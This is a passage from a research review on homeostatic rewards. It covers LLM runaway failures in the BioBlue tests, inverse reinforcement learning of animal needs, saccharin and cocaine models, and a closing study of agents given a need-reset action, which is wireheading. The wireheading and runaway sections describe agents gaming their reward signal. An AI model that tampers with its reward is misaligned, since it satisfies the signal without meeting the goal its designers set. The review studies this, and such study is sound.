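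Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. They write in their abstract that the failures emerge "reliably", but Pihlakas wrote in an earlier post that the models fail "occasionally". Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the failures, which start at different steps and can affect either objective. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Their annotated files contain only runs with some fault, and the numbering of the published examples implies that at least nine of ten GPT-4o mini runs with two setpoints had a fault, though some of those faults may be trivial.

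One of the published faults is certainly minor. In a run with two unlimited objectives, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 splits, finishing with totals of 659 and 571. If the reward is the logarithm of each total, the model lost less than 0.2 per cent of what it could have earned. Under the same reward, a GPT-4o mini run that ended with totals of 125 and 1,105 would have lost about 30 per cent.

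### Are the models maximising?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, which pushes one quantity up without limit and neglects everything else. They use the comparison to describe the behaviour and make no claim about its cause. It fairly describes where B ends up, but the individual steps don't look much like maximisation.

GPT-4o mini increased its requests for B in fives, from 15 to 325, apart from a few steps in which it fed A. It wasn't maximising B, since the supply was unlimited and it could have requested a million units at step 8. It wasn't maximising its reward either. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards in such runs turn negative and the model ignores them.

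The model continued to regulate A but no longer applied a setpoint to B. In all 25 published steps from step 8 onwards, it added to A if A was below its setpoint and to B otherwise. At step 100, when A was 6 below its setpoint, it added exactly 6 to A.

The runs with two unlimited objectives show the same gradual movement. In one run, which included the hint that balancing was beneficial, GPT-4o mini began with 5 units for each objective. It then shifted one unit per step from the first objective to the second until it reached 0 and 10, which it repeated for the remaining 95 steps. A model maximizing only the second objective would have chosen 0 and 10 from the start.

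### Repetition of earlier outputs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose another explanation that fits these sequences, self-imitation drift. A language model is trained to continue text, and after a few dozen steps much of its input is a list of its own actions. It may continue the pattern instead of working out what the current levels require. After 15, 20 and 25, for example, it may write 30 regardless of the level of B.

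*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this more plausible. It reports that a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, and that this effect, called self-conditioning, is a significant cause of failure in long tasks.

Repetition doesn't fully explain the failures. In the run that went wrong after step 41, the amounts added to B rose from about 3 to 10 and fell back with no obvious pattern. It is also unclear why the models coped with one setpoint, since they had just as many of their own actions to copy. A later version of the *BioBlue* abstract again proposes that the models tend to follow their recent action patterns, but the difference between one objective and several remains an open question.

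The models may stop treating "do nothing" as an option. In each of GPT-4o mini's three published runaways, the model chose 0 for both resources at least once before the runaway and in none of the published steps afterwards. A model that has to add something at every step would soon push its only level away from the setpoint if it had just one, but with two it can keep A near its setpoint and add to B on the other steps. This is only a guess from three runs, and whatever started the runaways could equally have caused the missing zeros.

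### Context, arithmetic and wording

A model might also fail because it loses track of its instructions. However, all 100 steps fitted in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the latest message was enough to choose the right action. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar finding from Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine. Breakdowns in that test had no clear link to the moment a model's context window filled up. A model may still give less weight to instructions far back in the text, and *BioBlue* doesn't test for that.

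Weak arithmetic does not explain the runaways well. The two levels are independent, so the model only has to do the single-setpoint calculation twice, and GPT-4o mini was still doing it correctly for A at step 100. A single mistake can matter more when the damage is permanent. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes language-model agents that shared a renewable resource over 120 rounds. In ordinary rounds they divided only the half they could safely harvest, but then in one round they divided the whole stock and destroyed it. That failure was sudden, whereas B went wrong over dozens of steps, so the model had many chances to notice.

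Small errors can also build up without any obvious slip. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) predicts that a model's advantage over chance decays exponentially with the length of its reasoning, even if there is only one path to follow. Such noise should disturb A as much as B and push levels down as well as up, so it doesn't explain a steady count in fives. The paper also describes models that get stuck in a local pattern or an oscillation, which is closer to what GPT-4o mini did.

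The bare format could partly explain the runaways. The prompt contains little besides numbers, and its instructions end with "optimise for the best rewards", which might encourage the model to look for something to increase. The success with one setpoint shows that the format and this phrase aren't enough to cause a runaway on their own. But the wording clearly matters with two unlimited objectives, because Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded once the instructions stated that balancing them earns more reward. It had already been told that returns diminish, so without the hint it may have failed to infer that it should balance the objectives.

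Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that the way companies train language models contributes to these failures. If training adds up scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights, a model may learn that a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. A weighted sum can favour an extreme over a balance, as in the example of the three places to live. But a model with a fixed preference for extremes should choose them from the first step, and these models started out balanced. The theory also doesn't explain why a model would overshoot a setpoint when doing so lowers the reward.

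### Controls that would separate the explanations

Pihlakas's 2025 post lists experiments that could decide between these accounts. The most useful one would show the model only the latest state. If the runaways then disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause, but if the model was shown that B was 300 units too high and still added more, the cause would have to be something else. Pihlakas also suggests inserting a runaway into the history of a run that is going well, to test whether the model continues it.

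Repeating the instructions at intervals would test whether the model had lost track of them. Giving "do nothing" a positive name and replacing the word "reward" with "penalty" would test the effect of wording. Pihlakas also proposes an automatic detector that would supply the missing failure rates by flagging runs in which the model maximised one objective for more than a set number of steps. The February 2026 version of *BioBlue* still treats these questions as open and reports no results from such controls.

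### The gridworld benchmarks

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) had already introduced a more complicated set of tests, in which an agent has to move around a map of 25 usable squares. There are eight main environments and an introductory one that just rewards eating. The table gives average scores on maps that changed between episodes. "Best trained agent" means the best of nine versions of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained for about a million steps.

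| Environment | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food (introductory) | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Dangerous squares | −1.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Wandering predators | −3.8 | 19.2 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
| Food with a setpoint | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food that regrows | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Food and drink with setpoints | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
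| The same, plus gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
| Sharing food with another agent | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

GPT-4o mini found and ate food as well as any agent, but when food had a setpoint, it did slightly worse than the agent that moved at random. The trained agents did no better than the random agent in that test, so the difficulty isn't unique to language models. The trained agents may have needed more practice, since the four-legged agents that learned to balance two nutrients trained for 150 million steps. The random agent did best when food could regrow, because it found food so slowly that the food had time to spread.

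These scores are weak evidence about runaways. Pihlakas ran GPT-4o mini only once per environment, with 400 steps of practice and 400 of testing, and the model saw no rewards during the test. The model's score with two setpoints is exactly twice its score with one, and on fixed maps two of the trained agents got exactly the same pair of scores. These look like the scores for hardly eating or drinking at all, which would be neglect rather than overconsumption.

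In the gridworlds, GPT-4o mini's context window overflowed only in the two environments with gold, but the model also failed with food alone. This is a little more evidence that context overflow doesn't explain all of its failures.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of *BioBlue*, or results from running it on models released in 2026. Its findings therefore concern two small models from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that larger models can carry out more turns of a simple task before they fail, though that task had no setpoints.

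Tests with shared resources gave similar results. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of agents run by small models such as Llama-3-8B never sustained a shared resource beyond the first month. Larger models such as GPT-4o lasted longer, but no model preserved the resource in every run of all three scenarios. In *Theory of Scene*, agents using the paper's own coordination method kept a fishery at full capacity until the closing rounds of a 120-round game, when using it up was the best move. Agents using two other methods lost theirs earlier. With the right support, agents can therefore sustain at least a single shared stock over a long run. Maintaining two independent setpoints is a different problem, and GPT-4o mini failed most dramatically at it.

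## Can an observer predict what such an agent will do?

An observer who knows an agent's need levels can often predict its next choice, but without that knowledge, the choices may seem to have no pattern. Suppose the simulated animal that needs food and company, each with a setpoint of 10, can choose 3 units of either in the morning and again at noon. In the morning, with food at 4 and company at 8, it chooses food. At noon, with food at 9 and company at 5, it chooses company. Under the drive formula with n = 4 and m = 2, the morning rewards are 26.4 for food and 0.2 for company, and the noon rewards are −0.3 for food and 20.9 for company.

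An observer who assumes one fixed reward has to find one value each for food and company that fits both choices. If the agent picks each half the time, the best fit makes them equally valuable. The observer then predicts later choices no better than a coin toss, and may conclude that the agent is indifferent or erratic.

### Choices that look inconsistent

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences are unremarkable, but an observer who ignored the times would see them as circular, which would break a basic rule of rational choice.

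Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that unnoticed differences in hunger explained some reports that animals choose irrationally. In those experiments, adding an inferior third option, called a decoy, changed the animals' preference between the first two. But animals learn about a decoy by eating from it, and some decoys supply more food than others, so a decoy can also change how hungry the animal is. The researchers let starlings choose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Even with no decoy, the birds preferred the larger amount more strongly when they had eaten less.

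The preference shifted in the same direction in a group of six birds whose intake differed between decoys (p = 0.06). In six other birds, the researchers evened out intake with extra food and found no shift. These groups are too small to rule out a weak effect of the decoys themselves, but hunger alone was enough to change the birds' preference. The starlings also took longer to start pecking when they had eaten more, so an observer could use the delay as a sign of hunger.

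Hidden needs can also make choices too easy to explain after the fact, because an observer who may assume any hunger level can account for almost any choice without being able to predict it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues warn that the direction of hunger's effect is hard to predict, since hungrier animals in some other experiments preferred the smaller, sooner reward.

### Same reward, different choices

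Two agents with the same reward function and the same need levels can act differently. Suppose both are hungry, and someone has moved the food from the left-hand room to the right-hand one. If only one agent has visited since the move, it goes right and the other goes left. The agents can also differ in how much they discount the future. If a snack worth 5 points is available now and a meal worth 20 is four steps away, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values the meal at 13.1 and waits. With γ = 0.5, the agent values the meal at 1.25 and takes the snack.

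Different reward functions can also produce the same record of choices. Suppose one agent has a food setpoint of 10 and a level of 4, and another has a setpoint of 13 and a level of 7. Both are 6 units short. The drive depends only on the gaps, so if food drains at a constant rate in both bodies, the agents will make the same choices indefinitely.

If food drains in proportion to its level, as it does in the agent built by Cos and colleagues, an observer can tell the two agents apart by how often they eat. With meals of 5 units and a time constant τ of 100 steps, the first agent has to eat about every 50 steps to keep its average food level at 10, and the second about every 38 steps to keep its average at 13. But the observer has to know how the agents' bodies work to infer this.

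### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer records situations and the agent's actions in them, then searches for the reward function that makes that record most likely. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. In a common model, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value, including the future rewards it leads to.

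If an agent under this model picks food over company in 73 of 100 identical choices, its value for food exceeds its value for company by ln(73/27), or about 1. An observer can infer only this difference from the choices, so values of 1 and 0 fit as well as 101 and 100.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two obstacles to inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so even a perfect record leaves some ambiguity. The behavioural model is also always partly wrong for people, who don't discount delays or treat risks as standard models assume. These obstacles matter to someone who wants to know what the agent is after, but not much to someone who only wants to copy its behaviour.

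Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without any behavioural model. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = the observed policy.

For any policy and any reward R, there is some planner p that makes this equation true. An agent that walks to the kitchen may want food and plan well. It may want to avoid food but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that sends it to the kitchen whatever the reward is.

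Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one of the simplest explanations includes the planner that ignores rewards, and that the reversed agent is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of their argument is semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how the agent reasons, and that these can't come from watching it.

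Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less of an obstacle to prediction than it sounds, because they assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and so can predict every action without knowing the reward. Prediction becomes harder when circumstances change. If the kitchen closes and food appears elsewhere, an agent that wants food will eventually follow it, while one that walks to the kitchen out of habit will not. A developer who wrote the reward and chose the training method has much of the information that this observer lacks, though the agent may still learn values the developer did not intend.

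Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, make a similar point about beliefs. A person may attribute a racing heart to attraction or to exercise, and behave differently in each case. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that facts about the inside of the body could narrow down the possible rewards. They also propose starting with the worm *C. elegans*, which doesn't learn to associate cues over time, so an observer wouldn't have to guess what it expects. They have yet to test this proposal, but it fits the example of food and company, where knowing the two need levels removes most of the uncertainty.

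### What a hidden need level adds

When an observer can't see an agent's need level, the reward appears to depend on the past, because the same meal has a different value after an earlier one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such rewards as a reward machine, which has a limited number of internal modes and moves between them when certain events occur. "Hungry" and "full" could be two modes, with a meal moving the machine from the first to the second, but a need with many levels would require many modes.

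The observer also has to separate the size of the agent's shortage from how much the shortage counts. Suppose the drive is a weighted sum of squared gaps. One unit of food at a gap of x then earns w(2x − 1), where w is the weight. An agent with a weight of 1 and a gap of 6 gets 11 points, the same as an agent with a weight of 11 and a gap of 1, so the observer can't tell them apart from the first bite. The next bite would earn 9 points for the first agent and −11 for the second, so the second stops eating. Records that continue until the agent has had enough are therefore much more useful than records that cover only hungry agents.

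### Changing rewards inferred from mice

Researchers have tested several methods on the same recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 places. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not short of water and had none in the maze. Each mouse explored freely for seven hours.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed that each mouse's reward is a changing mixture of a few fixed maps:

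rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜu₁(s) + α₂,ₜu₂(s) + …

Each map u gives a reward for every place s, and its weight α changes gradually with time t. This keeps the problem manageable because, on a path of 20 steps, two maps and their weights require only 294 unknown numbers, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward for each place at each step.

The method recovered a "water" map and a "home" map from 160 paths by the thirsty mice. Water had the higher reward at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded them for leaving the entrance. Ashwood and colleagues report that the method was far better than methods with a fixed reward at predicting paths not used to fit it, though they show the gain only in graphs.

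Ashwood and colleagues suggest that water lost value as the mice became full and tired. Six seconds seems too short for the mice to tire much, and the experiment did not measure thirst. A mouse that had just drunk also had to wait for more water, so it had a reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. The method needs over a hundred paths, and the researchers first selected paths that resembled each other.

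An animal may instead switch abruptly from one goal to another. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models such switches, but the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal, which describes thirst poorly because thirst builds up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a switch depend on where a mouse is, and the reward depend on where it has just been.

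Ke and colleagues applied a model to 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, and found three goals: water, home and exploration. When the goal was exploration, the model assigned a mouse at the water port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense because the mice had to wait between drinks. On recordings not used for fitting, the model predicted behaviour better than a single-reward model or simpler switching models.

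*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed amount of history with a small neural network that summarises the whole history so far. The table gives the paper's scores for the maze. The last column converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual move, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Average log-likelihood on unseen recordings | Typical probability |
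|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | −0.87 | 42% |
| Ke and colleagues, three rewards | −0.73 | 48% |
| Sheng and colleagues, three rewards | −0.65 | 52% |
| Sheng and colleagues, six rewards | −0.52 | 59% |

Switching rewards therefore improve prediction, but the models still assign about half the probability to moves the mouse doesn't make. The newest model's lead may also be partly artificial, because in the maze its network receives the mouse's current move as well as its position when it estimates the current goal. The score may therefore measure how well the model explains a finished record more than how well it forecasts. The score also keeps rising as the researchers add rewards, so it can't establish that mice have exactly three goals.

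Sheng and colleagues' simulated test is closer to the case of a hidden need. An agent heads for a goal but may give up, with a probability that rises by 15 percentage points each time it hits a barrier, up to 90 per cent. The observer can't see how many barriers the agent has hit. Their model's estimate of the agent's current aim followed this hidden count, and the model predicted behaviour slightly better than the memoryless switching model. But a single-reward method had a smaller error for the value of pursuing the goal (2.06 against 2.40), even though Sheng and colleagues write that their model had the lowest error for both aims.

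A switch in an agent's reward does not show that the agent has a need. When Sheng and colleagues applied the model to recordings of robot arms that people controlled remotely, it divided them into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These are stages of a task, and the arms had no internal resource that was running low.

Ke and colleagues also studied mice in an empty arena with no explicit reward, and compared five inferred rewards with dopamine measurements. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so only some of the rewards were moderately correlated with dopamine. In these recordings, adding history to the reward made predictions worse. Another method, in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), can model continuous movement but recovers rewards only when the possible situations form a discrete set.

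A stronger test is to change the need on purpose. Ke and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used inverse reinforcement learning to identify different temperature-seeking strategies in fed and unfed worms. The experimenters already knew which worms were hungry, so they didn't have to infer it.

### What known need levels make predictable

An observer who knows that the agent is 6 units short of food and 4 short of company, and that it can get one unit at a time without travelling, can predict that it will first take two units of food, then alternate between the two needs, and stop after ten units. If both gaps are 6 and the agent can choose either two units of food or one unit of each, it will take one of each. Juechems and Summerfield note a parallel in early conditioning experiments, where animals valued a cue for both food and water more than a cue for only one.

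The sizes of the offers matter too. In an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield describe, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money in proportion to the smaller of the two totals, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Both the existing imbalance and the numbers on offer helped predict their choices. The payment rule rewarded balance, so the experiment doesn't show that people have setpoints for either animal.

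To predict which offer an agent will take, an observer sometimes needs to know its drive formula as well as its levels and setpoints. Suppose an agent with a gap of 6 in food and 4 in company can have either one unit of food or three of company. It takes the food if the exponent n in its drive formula is 4, but the company if n is 2.

An observer can predict how an agent will prepare for a shortage if they also know what the agent expects. Suppose the kitchen is about to close for eight steps, food falls by 1 per step, and the drive is the square of the food gap. An agent that starts at its setpoint of 10 accumulates a total drive of 204. Eating up to 14 first reduces the total to 60, the lowest possible. With γ close to 1, the agent should therefore eat about 4 units more than it currently needs, which an observer who doesn't know about the closure would mistake for greed.

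Severe deprivation makes some extreme choices predictable. With the same drive, a meal of 3 units earns 9 points at a gap of 3 and 45 at a gap of 9. If the only route to the meal is dangerous and taking it subtracts 20 points, the agent will refuse the route at small gaps and take it once the gap reaches about 5. A developer who tests only well-fed agents would never see them take it.

Gambling for survival is harder to predict. Juechems and Summerfield point out that birds take more risks at dusk to get enough energy for a cold night, and explain this by treating the amount needed as a setpoint. The drive formula doesn't always give that result. Suppose an agent at food 2 needs 6 to survive the night, and can choose a certain meal of 3 or a coin toss for 6 or nothing. With a setpoint of 10, the average drive is 25 after the meal and 34 after the toss, so the agent takes the meal and dies.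 It makes the same choice with a setpoint of 6. If the setpoint is 10 and dying adds a penalty of 100, the averages become 125 for the meal and 84 for the toss, so the agent gambles. To predict its choice, an observer has to know whether the reward includes such a penalty.

An agent can also depart from all these predictions because what it learned is out of date, as Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals did with the blue balls. An observer who knew only the animals' need levels and setpoints would not have detected the mistake.

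### What a developer should log

A developer can record most of what an outside observer has to guess. The table lists the most useful measurements at each step.

| Measurement | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| True need levels and the agent's gauge readings | Whether an odd choice came from a real shortage or a faulty gauge |
| Setpoints, weights, exponents, discount factor and penalties, with any changes | Which outcomes the reward favours at those levels |
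| Options within reach, including those the agent rejected | Whether it ignored food or had none available |
| Learned value of each option, separately for each need if possible | What the agent expected before it acted |
| Change in each need level after the action | Whether the outcome matched that expectation |
| Moves the agent made at random to explore | Which choices say nothing about its needs |

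To check whether these records improve prediction, the developer can switch off learning, set the need levels by hand and write down a forecast before each run. The tests should include levels close to the fatal limits. The developer can then compare these forecasts with those of someone who sees the same situations but assumes a fixed reward. If the developer's forecasts are no more accurate, the agent probably isn't using its need levels as the designer intended.

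## Can an agent satisfy the signal without meeting the need?

An agent can earn a reward without meeting a need, because its reward depends on what it senses or predicts, which may differ from what happens in its body. For the same reason, it can meet a need and earn no reward. A developer therefore needs to log the agent's true need levels as well as its gauge readings.

### Estimated and true effects

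Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, before the animal has digested any of it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will change the body, and computes the reward from that estimate. If K̂ is the estimated effect and K is the true one, the reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂),

but the internal state becomes H + K. The table shows what can happen to an agent that is 4 units short of food or water, if its drive is the square of the shortage.

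| Outcome | Estimated effect | True effect | Reward | Actual fall in drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water by mouth | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Water put into the stomach | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Saccharin, which has no calories | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Keramati and Gutkin note that seeking reward is equivalent to staying near the setpoint only if the estimate is unbiased. Even an unbiased estimate distorts the reward slightly if it is noisy. If the agent is equally likely to estimate the drink at 1 unit or 3, its reward is 7 or 15, an average of 11 instead of 12.

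A designer could avoid estimates by waiting to reward the measured change in the need level, but the reward would then arrive long after the action that earned it. If γ is 0.9 per minute, a reward that arrives half an hour later counts for only about 4 per cent as much as an immediate one.

### Water by mouth and water in the stomach

In 1969, McFarland separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key gave one group water by mouth and the other group water through a tube into the stomach.

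Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that drank by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then stopped as their thirst faded. The animals with the tube did not learn to use the yellow key, although it supplied the same amount of water and could have met their need.

Water in the stomach still reduced thirst. When the experimenters varied how much of the water came by mouth and how much by tube, the animals stopped after the same total amount. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that gets half of each portion by tube learns to expect only half a portion, so it pecks more slowly but ends at the same level. They predict that real animals will also take longer to satisfy their thirst when less of the water comes by mouth.

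These results answer part of the old objection to Hull's theory. Food injected into a vein reduces an animal's drive but has no taste, so its estimated effect is zero and the animal gets no reward. The evidence on food put into the stomach is more mixed, and Keramati and Gutkin claim only that it sometimes fails to reward animals.

### Saccharin and rich food

Saccharin produces the opposite error. Its sweetness leads the animal to expect calories that never arrive, so the animal gets a reward and stays hungry. At a shortage of 4 units, 2-unit portions of real food would earn the agent 12 points, then 4, then −4, so it would stop after two. If it ate saccharin and estimated each portion at 2 units, every portion would earn 12 points because the shortage would never shrink. Ten portions would earn 120 points, although the agent's drive started at only 16.

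The agent can stop eating saccharin if it learns that saccharin meets its need less than it estimated. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals learn some of these estimates from experience and can correct them, while evolution may have fixed others. An agent would keep eating saccharin if its designer had fixed the estimate.

Rich food is a different problem, because it does meet the need. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for taste that doesn't depend on hunger:

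r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

For a squared drive, this has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If a meal supplies 3 units (K) and its taste is worth 12 points (T), the agent behaves as if its setpoint were 2 units higher. At its real setpoint, another meal earns −9 + 12 = 3 points, so it keeps eating. In their simulation, an agent that started 50 units short settled at its setpoint on ordinary food and above it on tastier but equally nutritious food. When both foods were available, it preferred the tastier one.

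Food with no nutritional value is worse in this respect, because T/(2K) grows without limit as K approaches zero. The agent never becomes full enough for the drive to outweigh the taste.

### Cocaine

A drug can also change a need level directly. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017), Keramati, Durand and colleagues assume that cocaine raises a level that the brain regulates, probably one linked to dopamine. A dose is therefore rewarding while that level is below its setpoint. In the model, each dose also slightly raises the setpoint, which falls slowly during abstinence.

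This explains why rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day took a low, steady amount, while rats that could take it for six hours gradually increased their intake to a level 200 per cent higher. In the model, 23 hours without the drug are enough for the setpoint to recover from one hour of use, but 18 hours are not enough after six. The body also clears cocaine faster when there is more of it, so a rat with a higher setpoint needs more infusions per hour to stay at it.

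The rats do seem to regulate a level. When researchers changed the dose size, the rats changed how often they took it, and their total intake varied little. Keramati and Gutkin's earlier simulation had predicted a short burst of lever presses after a sudden fall in dose. Keramati and colleagues tested this in 21 rats by cutting the dose from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams halfway through a two-hour session. As predicted, the first two gaps between infusions after the change were significantly shorter than the later ones.

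They also predicted that rats with a higher setpoint would start pressing at a lower dose and reach a higher maximum rate. In earlier data from 17 rats, those that started at lower doses did tend to reach higher maximum rates (p < 0.01). This test is indirect because nobody had measured the rats' setpoints.

The model's weakest point is its starting condition. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, but a rat at its setpoint would get no reward from its first dose, so the rats that learn must already have had a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave the animals understimulated. They cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats that lived together in an enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats kept alone. But they concede that there is no objective measure of the deficit apart from drug-taking, which makes this part of the theory hard to refute.

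*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* describes a different fault, one in the prediction error from which the animal learns. In this model, the drug produces a rise in dopamine that learning can't cancel, so the animal overvalues the actions that lead to the drug. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that such models neglect the psychological and social reasons people take drugs. In the homeostatic model, an animal's surroundings matter only through their effect on the size of its deficit.

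A designer looking for a fault might check whether anything can change a need level or setpoint without meeting the need, if using the homeostatic model, or check the error signal the agent learns from, if using the other model.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

Wireheading means raising the reward by tampering with the signal that produces it, without achieving what the signal stands for. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a homeostatic reward prevents this by limiting how much an agent can gain, using two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps.

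The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need ran from 0 (satisfied) to 1, started at 0.5 and grew at every step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, and picking up an object or opening a door reduced the matching need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent earned the usual drive-reduction reward, plus a separate reward of up to 1 for finishing the puzzle.

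Metoyer then gave some agents a reset action that set all three needs to zero and did nothing else. He trained them with proximal policy optimisation for 2 million steps per run. This method estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and usually rescales those estimates within each small batch of experience. He ran DoorKey with and without the rescaling. He counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

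| Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In KeyCorridor, agents with the reset succeeded in none of their 20 runs, and agents without it succeeded in all 20.

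The reset also made agents do worse than they did without any homeostatic reward. With rescaling on, agents rewarded only for finishing DoorKey solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward at the slower growth rate raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so it would be an exaggeration to say they learned to wirehead. They pressed the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, while an agent choosing evenly among the seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. Their needs stayed low throughout, which is why Metoyer calls them satisfied.

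### Why the best policy still solves the puzzle

Rewards for drive reduction cancel along any path, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, leaving a total equal to the starting drive minus amounts that can't be negative. The starting drive is 0.75, so no policy can earn more than that from its needs, however often it resets them. The first press can earn all of it at once. Each later press only recovers the reward the agent has lost since the previous press as its needs grew.

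An agent that never finishes the puzzle thus earns at most 0.75 in total. Suppose another agent presses the reset once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, the median length of the shortest route in DoorKey. If its needs did not grow, it would earn 0.75 from the reset and, with Metoyer's discount factor of 0.99, about 0.82 from the goal, for a total of 1.57. The agent doesn't have to choose between the reset and the goal, because pressing the reset once takes only one step.

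Metoyer checked this with growing needs by searching for the shortest solution in 200 layouts of each puzzle and adding up the rewards along it. At the growth rates he used with the reset, the best route he tried used the reset once or twice, then finished the puzzle, and always earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

Without the reset, the shortest route also earned more than 0.75 at almost every growth rate. The exception was DoorKey at the fastest rate, 1/20, where the needs grew so much during the walk that the route earned 0.75 or less in 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the total above 0.75 in all of them.

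The objective therefore favours solving the puzzle, and the failure comes from how the agent learns. Metoyer notes that in most earlier work on wireheading, tampering was the best way to maximise the reward, so the only question was whether agents would find it.

### Why the agents may have failed to learn

Metoyer offers an explanation that he did not test. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which should keep its needs near zero and earn most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. After that, the frequent small rewards for pressing at the right time may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when the algorithm rescales each batch.

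Half of the agents reached the goal early, within about 27,000 steps, and only 1 of 80 never reached it. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had shown clear signs of learning the puzzle before declining. This is consistent with agents reaching the goal by chance and learning little from it. The role of rescaling remains unclear, because without it even agents rewarded only for finishing DoorKey failed in all 20 runs.

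The reset also removes most of the reward that guides the agent to the key. Picking up the key normally earns 0.25 at the start of an episode, because it reduces a need from 0.5 to zero. Ten steps after a reset, with a growth rate of 1/160, it earns only about 0.004. But the lost guidance can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no homeostatic reward also lacked it and still solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs.

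### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer next subtracted a fixed cost for each press in DoorKey, with rescaling on and a growth rate of 1/160.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Average success rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 4% |
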